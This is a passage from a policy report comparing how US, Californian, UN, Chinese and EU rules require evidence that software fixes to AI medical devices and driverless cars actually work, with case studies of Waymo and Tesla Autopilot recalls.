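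A maker can check whether the plan's tests detect the fault by running the faulty version through them. If it passes, the tests can't distinguish it from a repaired version, so a pass by the updated device is no evidence that the fix removed the cause. The maker can add cases like the incident, but the FDA has not agreed in advance how many of them the device must get right. The maker would then do better to submit the fix to the FDA or amend the plan, which generally also requires a submission.

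### Reporting a correction

Manufacturers must report many fixes to the FDA even when the fixes don't need clearance. Under 21 CFR Part 806, a manufacturer that corrects or removes devices to reduce a risk to health generally has 10 working days to report the correction or removal. A software update to devices already in hospitals can count as a correction. If the manufacturer decides that it doesn't have to report a correction or removal, it must keep a record of its reasons.

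The report covers what went wrong, which devices are affected and what the maker is doing about it. It is not an application for approval of the fix. A repair that restores the device to its specification may therefore need a report but no 510(k). The reverse may be true of an improvement unrelated to any hazard.

The 2022 law exempts changes made under an authorised plan only from the need for a new submission. A maker that uses its plan to correct a dangerous fault may therefore still have to report the update as a correction.

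### Evidence from plans and recalls

Few devices have a plan so far. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 28 of the 168 devices the FDA authorised in 2024, or 16.7 per cent, had one. Fifteen of those 28 were radiology devices. These figures don't show how many makers have used their plans.

The maker of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, has used its plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes the update. The new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original, and no patient could appear in both the training and the test data. The protocol also required checking that the new version performed no worse than the old one in subgroups. This is a good design for testing an improvement, but after an incident, meeting the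 original targets would be weaker evidence of safety, because the version that failed had met them too.

The largest body of evidence about failures comes from recalls. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) is a cross-sectional study of 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. MedTech Dive reports that 60 of them (6.3 per cent) accounted for 182 recall events. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement, and about 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the numbers.

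The many early recalls suggest that ordinary use soon exposed faults that the original tests had missed. But recalls also skew early partly because the study ended before newer devices, such as those authorised in mid-2024, had reached their second year.

Devices without clinical validation were also more likely to be recalled. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls* similarly found that, among 903 devices, those missing information about clinical studies were more likely to be recalled. Problems with incorrect use were associated with about 3.3 times the hazard of recall, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 0.97 to 10.71, which just includes 1, meaning no effect. Neither study proves that clinical trials prevent recalls, since a company that pays for a trial may also take more care over its software.

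These results provide little evidence about whether fixes last. An average of three recall events per recalled device could mean that corrections failed or that new faults appeared, but one problem can also lead to several recall numbers. To find out, researchers would have to identify the software version behind each recall and track how the corrected version performed. The FDA did part of this in its count from the 1990s, when it traced most software recalls to changes made after the first release.

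There is even less public evidence on how devices perform after updates. A test like Fibresolve's compares versions before release, but a hospital's patients and equipment may differ from those in the test. Makers could publish results from actual use separately for each version, as with driverless cars' mileage, so that outsiders could see whether an update had helped.

### Europe and Canada

In the European Union, independent assessors called notified bodies do much of the work that the FDA does in the United States. Under Regulation 2017/745, if a notified body has certified a high-risk device's technical documentation, the manufacturer needs its approval for any change that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. Unlike the test for a 510(k), this one does not require that the change could have a significant effect, so on paper it is stricter.

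The EU's transitional rules let manufacturers keep selling certain devices certified under the older directives for a limited period, provided they make no "significant change" to the design or intended purpose. The EU's guidance on this rule, MDCG 2020-3, generally treats a change to an algorithm as significant, but not the correction of an error that poses no safety risk.

A device might then lose its right to remain on sale because its maker fixed a dangerous error. The guidance prevents this by exempting corrective actions that a national authority has assessed and accepted. The exemption removes a reason for makers to delay repairs, but it concerns the device's legal status and is not evidence that a repair works.

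*Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) contrasts the FDA's change control plans for devices that keep learning with the EU's reliance on its general AI Act.

Canada's rules are closer to those of the United States. The maker of a device in either of the two highest risk classes must get an amended licence before selling a version with a significant change, defined as one that could reasonably be expected to affect safety or effectiveness. Health Canada's 2025 guidance on machine-learning devices accepts predetermined change control plans, which let a maker make authorised changes without a separate amendment for each. Health Canada, the FDA and the British regulator published joint principles for such plans in 2023, and Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the AI Trends in Medical Devices Panel* (2025) describes their adoption as growing worldwide.

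### FDA guidance in 2026

In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on two other subjects, low-risk wellness products and software that supports clinical decisions, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists final guidance on change control plans for medical devices in general among the FDA's priorities for the year. At the end of April, Maynard Nexsen's *The AI in SaMD Trifecta* (2026) still treated documents from late 2024 and early 2025 as the core of the framework for AI devices.

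The FDA has also published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), the agency suggests that makers could benchmark a modified device again, and asks how to evaluate an automated agent that supervises such a device. The agency does not specify what evidence a maker needs if a language model acting as a judge selected the change.

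Suppose a device gives unsafe advice about a rare drug interaction, and the maker tries to fix it by using a language model to choose the best of 20 retrained versions. If the language model also lacks information about the interaction, it may choose a version that explains the same unsafe advice more clearly. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* proposes that makers document an independent clinical evaluation of any such change under the plan's protocol, though nobody has yet tested how practical that would be.

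## Who judges a fix to a driverless car or other AI system

In the United States, a company can usually change a driverless car's software without asking anyone for permission, whereas the maker of a medical device often has to ask the FDA before releasing a change. Other jurisdictions require more, but even there the maker often decides whether a change needs approval.

### Self-certification and recalls in the United States

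US carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, without getting NHTSA's approval first. The standards cover features such as brakes, lights and crash protection, but no federal standard tests whether a computer can drive safely in traffic.

NHTSA can check a certification after the manufacturer has made it. Tesla began commercial service with its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, on 3 September 2026. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency opened an audit the same day, covering about 1,000 vehicles. It is examining how far Tesla's certification depended on deciding that some standards do not apply to such a car.

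The law on safety defects covers bad driving by software. A manufacturer that finds such a defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days and provide a free remedy. NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020), the 2020 edition of the recall regulation, 49 CFR Part 573, requires the report to describe the manufacturer's "program for remedying the defect", including how it will reimburse owners who have already paid for a repair. The manufacturer does not have to prove that the remedy works. If a vehicle breaks a federal standard, the manufacturer must submit the test results it used to establish the problem, but it does not have to submit test results for the remedy.

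Waymo reported its school-bus recall on an NHTSA form that has separate fields for the reimbursement period and the costs covered, but none for tests of the remedy. In the report's chronology, Waymo wrote that it released the hotfix "following successful validation", but it gave no results. By the time it filed the report, every affected car had been running the new software for more than three weeks.

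NHTSA replies to each recall report with a letter listing what the manufacturer still has to provide. After Waymo's flooded-road recall, NHTSA asked for a description of the missing remedy. The letter about closed freeway lanes, NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), reminds Waymo to submit copies of its owner notices and to file eight quarterly reports followed by three annual ones. NHTSA did not ask for evidence that the remedy works in either letter.

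The letter about freeway lanes describes the remedy as still under development, although Waymo had begun installing it the day before. Waymo sent NHTSA a detailed description of the remedy a week after its cars started returning to freeways. Manufacturers have five working days to report new information about a remedy, so the regulator may learn what a fix consists of only after the public has started relying on it.

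The quarterly reports measure how many vehicles have received the remedy. Tesla's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), for example, lists 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8 per cent. That would be a good measure of success for a recall that replaced cracked bolts with sound ones, but for a software fix it shows only that the cars have the new version.

NHTSA can open a recall query if it doubts a remedy. Three of the ten newest investigations it listed in late November 2026 were recall queries, concerning Waymo's school-bus fix, a software update for frozen rear-view cameras in Ford pickups, and loose parts in truck and bus batteries. Under 49 U.S.C. 30120(e), the agency can also hold a hearing on whether a manufacturer has met its duty to remedy a defect, and order the manufacturer to take specific action if it has not.

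### The inquiry into Tesla's Autopilot remedy

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver must supervise it and take over when necessary. NHTSA analysed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023 (*Autopilot System Driver Controls*, 2024). It set aside 489, for example because the data were insufficient or the other driver was at fault. It concluded from the rest that Autopilot encouraged drivers to trust it and did too little to keep them attentive. Misuse apparently played a part in at least 13 fatal crashes.

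Tesla filed a recall on 12 December 2023, after two months of meetings with NHTSA. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes:

- an option to switch Autopilot on with one pull of the stalk instead of two, so that a driver who accidentally overrides the steering also cancels the cruise control and notices the car slowing
- stricter checks on the driver's attention near traffic lights and stop signs off the highway
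- closer monitoring just after the driver switches Autopilot on
- a one-week suspension of Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings
- larger warning text, higher on the screen, in two models

All five are meant to change the driver's behaviour. The driving software could have stayed as it was, so a replay of a crash could not show whether the remedy worked unless it included a model of how a distracted person responds to a larger warning.

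On 25 April 2024, NHTSA closed the original investigation because of the recall and opened a query into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists the reasons for the query, including 20 crashes of cars that already had the remedy. The mix of crashes was almost the same as in the earlier investigation.

| Type of crash | Before the remedy | With the remedy |
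|---|---|---|
| Front of the car hit something in its path | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
| Driver accidentally cancelled the steering | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |
| Car left the road on a slippery surface | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |

If the single-pull option had prevented many crashes of the second type, that type's share should have fallen, but 20 crashes are too few to rule out such an effect. If the remedy had halved crashes of that type and had no effect on the others, a sample of 20 would still include five or more of them about 12 per cent of the time. A remedy that reduced all three types equally would not change any type's share. NHTSA needed mileage to tell whether crashes had become rarer, so it asked Tesla for the weekly miles driven with and without the remedy.

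NHTSA also had doubts unrelated to crash counts. When its engineers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference in when warnings began between the old and new software. The single-pull option was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers who turned it on could turn it off again, even while driving. Tesla had also adjusted the sensitivity of the monitoring after release, so the remedy had already changed when NHTSA was assessing it.

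Tesla had released updates outside the recall to reduce crashes on wet roads and in fast turn lanes. NHTSA asked why the recall did not include them and how many crashes the company had expected each update to prevent. A maker that treats a safety fix as an ordinary improvement does not have to file a recall report on it, so the regulator may learn of it only by chance.

The agency also asked whether Tesla had predicted how many crashes the remedy would prevent, and whether it had tested the changes on people. These are the right questions, but NHTSA didn't ask them until May 2024, about five months after the recall. Koopman, quoted in Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*, thought the recall had done little to solve the problem and accused Tesla of doing as little as it could get away with. But 20 crashes among about two million cars might be a much lower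 rate than before.

There was no sign of a decision by early December 2026, more than two and a half years after the query began. *NHTSA Safety Defect Investigations*, an independent online list with no date, shows the query as open.

NHTSA sometimes closes an investigation without a recall. It did so for a Tesla feature that moves the car by remote control, after Tesla updated the software to better detect obstacles and blocked cameras. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that the agency considered the incidents too rare and minor for further action.

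### California's permits

NHTSA's rules apply to vehicles in every state, but a state can decide who may operate driverless cars on its roads. In California, a company needs a permit from the DMV to test them and another to deploy them. The DMV can suspend or revoke a deployment permit if it determines from the cars' performance that they are not safe for public use. It can also act if a company misrepresents safety information, which was one of its grounds for suspending Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, after a car had dragged a pedestrian.

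Suspending a permit stops the whole service, which is excessive if the cars are dangerous only on freeways. In April 2025 the DMV proposed rules that would let it use narrower measures, such as limits on where, how fast and in what weather a fleet may drive. Its November 2026 order to Waymo was a restriction of this kind.

That order puts the burden of proof on Waymo. According to KQED, the restriction remains until the company "demonstrates to the Department" that its correction is effective. Waymo therefore stays off the freeways if nobody can tell whether the new remedy works, whereas under federal law it could release its June remedy and return to freeways unless NHTSA found fault with it.

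The published condition does not define "effective". If the DMV wanted 95 per cent confidence that the cars enter fewer than one closed lane in 1,000, Waymo would need 2,995 independent closures without a failure. The order also bans driverless testing on freeways, but Waymo could collect this evidence with trained specialists on board. It would have to count as a failure every case in which a specialist had to keep the car out of a closed lane, because otherwise the record would measure how well the specialists drive.

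In California, a company needs the DMV's approval to extend where or how its driverless cars operate, for instance to a new area, but has generally not needed it for each software update within the approved domain. It can therefore install a retrained perception network across its whole fleet without a new approval. This is a reasonable way to limit exposure, but it does not match the technical risk, because retraining can invalidate far more of the earlier evidence than adding a few streets would.

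### Type approval under the United Nations rules

The European Union, Japan and many other countries apply vehicle regulations drawn up at the United Nations. An authority approves each type of vehicle or system before the maker can sell it, based on tests by an independent technical service. The United States and China do not take part in this system of mutual approvals.

UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, covers software updates. The maker first has to show that it has a sound process for managing them, and receives a certificate that lasts up to three years. For each update, it then has to work through several questions and record the answers:

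1. Which vehicles will receive the update, and is it compatible with their hardware and other software?
2. Does the update affect any system that has an approval, or a value that the approval fixed?
3. Does it add, change or switch on any function that was absent or disabled when the authority approved the vehicle?
4. Does it affect any other system that the vehicle needs to operate safely?

If a software update affects compliance with an approval, the maker must go back to the authority for an extension or a new approval before releasing the update. Software covered by a particular regulation carries an identification number that changes when the approval changes, so an inspector can check whether a car has the approved version.

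UN Regulation 157 sets requirements for how an automated lane-keeping system responds when another car cuts in. A change to how the system brakes in that situation therefore bears directly on its approval, unlike a new colour scheme for the menus. It is harder to tell whether retraining the camera network does, because the system may pass every test in the regulation but behave differently in thousands of scenes that those tests do not include.

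The maker answers these questions itself. The authority audits the maker's process and can inspect its records, but does not review every update. A maker that wrongly decides a change does not affect the approval may therefore release it without anyone else checking it. The FDA's flowchart also leaves the first decision to the maker.

The regulation also requires that the car be able to return to the previous software version or enter a safe state if an over-the-air installation fails. This requirement does not help if the new software installs successfully but drives badly.

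The UN forum has also drafted global rules for automated driving systems and scheduled a vote on them for June 2026. The rules rely less on a fixed list of track tests and require the maker to present a safety case, show that it has a safety management system, and monitor and report how its vehicles perform on the road. One version is for countries that use type approval, and another is for countries that don't, such as the United States. The safety case is probably the most useful element for judging a fix, because an assessor can ask which of its claims the incident disproved.

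### Updates in China

China combines approval with a duty to register updates. In February 2025, its industry ministry and market regulator issued a notice on connected cars with driver-assistance functions. Makers must register over-the-air updates with the ministry before releasing them. If an update changes a vehicle's approved technical parameters, the maker must also get the vehicle's approval changed. An update that adds automated driving needs permission first.

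The notice also forbids makers from using updates to hide defects. If an update corrects a safety defect, the maker has to treat it as a recall and file a recall plan with the market regulator. This addresses the problem NHTSA raised with Tesla, which had released some safety-related updates outside the recall. A separate national standard, GB 44496-2024, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. Its technical requirements for software updates resemble those of UN Regulation 156.

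Registering an update is weaker than getting it approved. Registration gives the authorities a record of what changed and when, which helps them connect a later cluster of accidents with a particular release, but it does not mean that anyone has checked the maker's tests.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including accuracy, robustness and human oversight. The provider must establish that a system meets these requirements, through a conformity assessment, before putting it on the market. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification".

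Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change made after the system went on the market or into service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed.

Most fixes made after an incident are unplanned, so whether the provider must repeat the assessment usually depends on whether the fix affects compliance. For example, an AI system that controls the pressure in a city's gas network might let it rise too far during a cold spell. If the operator lowers the pressure limit on a separate safety valve, the AI system itself has not changed. But if the provider retrains the system on cold-weather data, its accuracy and robustness may change throughout the year. The preamble to the Act refers to changes that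 "may affect" compliance, which suggests that the provider should repeat the assessment even if it expects the new version to be better.

For systems that continue to learn in use, the Act does not count changes to the system and its performance as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. This exemption resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plans, but the Act gives much less detail on the tests a provider must commit to.

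An outside body does not always carry out a new assessment. For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including the control of gas and electricity supplies, providers assess their own systems. An independent body is involved mainly when other product laws already require one, as they do for many medical devices.

The Act also largely leaves driverless cars, along with aircraft and trains, to the EU's vehicle-approval laws. The Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws, but the provision on substantial modification does not apply to the cars directly.

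Providers don't have to apply it yet, either. The original dates were 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and Parliament and the Council then settled on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

Under Article 73 of the Act, a provider investigating a serious incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Without the faulty version, nobody can check whether a reconstruction reproduces the failure or whether the new version behaves differently. A provider could easily obey this rule by keeping a complete copy of the old software and its data.

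### Who shows what, when and to whom

| Rules | Who must show what | When | Who receives the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US recalls | The maker describes the remedy; NHTSA investigates if it doubts it | Mostly after release | NHTSA; the public sees the report |
| California permits | The company shows that its correction works, once the DMV has restricted it | Before the restriction ends | The DMV |
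| UN vehicle approval | The maker shows continued compliance if the update affects an approval | Before release | The approval authority and its technical service |
| China | The maker registers the update, and gets approval for some kinds | Before release | The ministry, and the market regulator for recalls |
| EU AI Act | The provider shows compliance again after a substantial modification | Before the new version goes into use | Often only the provider, unless an authority asks |

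The American federal system requires the least evidence before release but publishes the most about what happens afterward. Anyone can read Waymo's recall reports and NHTSA's questions to Tesla. The approval systems require more evidence, but only the maker and the authority see most of it. A European researcher might know that an authority had approved an update but be unable to find out which tests it passed.

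Even in the United States, makers can ask NHTSA to keep commercially sensitive data confidential. In the public summary of its query into Ford's rear-view cameras, NHTSA refers to "a redacted number" of failures that Ford had reported. An outsider would need that number to judge the remedy. In California, too, Waymo won a court order in 2022 that stopped the DMV from publishing parts of the company's permit application.

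Regulators could require makers to publish, for each software version, how many closed lanes a fleet encountered and how many it entered. Makers have legitimate secrets, such as how their perception software works, but these counts would reveal little to a competitor.

### The case for self-certification

The best argument for letting makers release fixes without approval is that they can act quickly. Waymo began installing its school-bus hotfix six days after deciding to release it. If an authority had taken three months to review the change, the cars would have kept driving past stopped buses for longer, or Waymo would have had to withdraw them. Makers also know their systems far better than a regulator does, and have the recordings, the simulators and the engineers. A regulator that had to approve every release for every fleet would probably end up checking paperwork rather than the fixes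 themselves.

Government approval can also weaken the maker's sense of responsibility. Under self-certification, the company cannot say that the government accepted its tests. If the fix fails, the company faces another recall, lawsuits and possibly the loss of its state permits.

The argument about speed is much weaker when the maker can restrict the cars immediately and keep them restricted while someone examines the fix. A regulator could therefore let makers restrict their cars freely and require evidence only before they lift the restrictions, which is roughly what the DMV's order does for Waymo.

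### The case for prior approval

The best argument for requiring approval before release is that the maker holds the evidence and has the strongest interest in reading it favourably. If the maker has to persuade someone else first, it must predict what the fix will achieve, and later results can prove that prediction wrong. In December 2023, NHTSA could have asked Tesla how many crashes its remedy would prevent. The first few months of driving would then have tested Tesla's answer.

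Checking afterwards is also slow. NHTSA opened its query into the Autopilot recall 135 days after Tesla filed the recall, and its query into the school-bus fix 354 days after Waymo finished installing it. Neither query had produced a public finding by early December 2026. A regulator that must first collect evidence of failures has to wait for them to happen, which exposes people on the road to them.

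Approval helps only if the approver examines the right evidence. The FAA certified the 737 MAX before either crash, partly because it did not fully understand Boeing's assessments of MCAS. If an authority approved a fix to a driverless car because the car passed a replay of its accident, it would add delay and official approval without learning much that the maker didn't already know. To do better, the authority would need its own held-out tests, access to the old and new versions, and staff who can find cases where the two behave differently.
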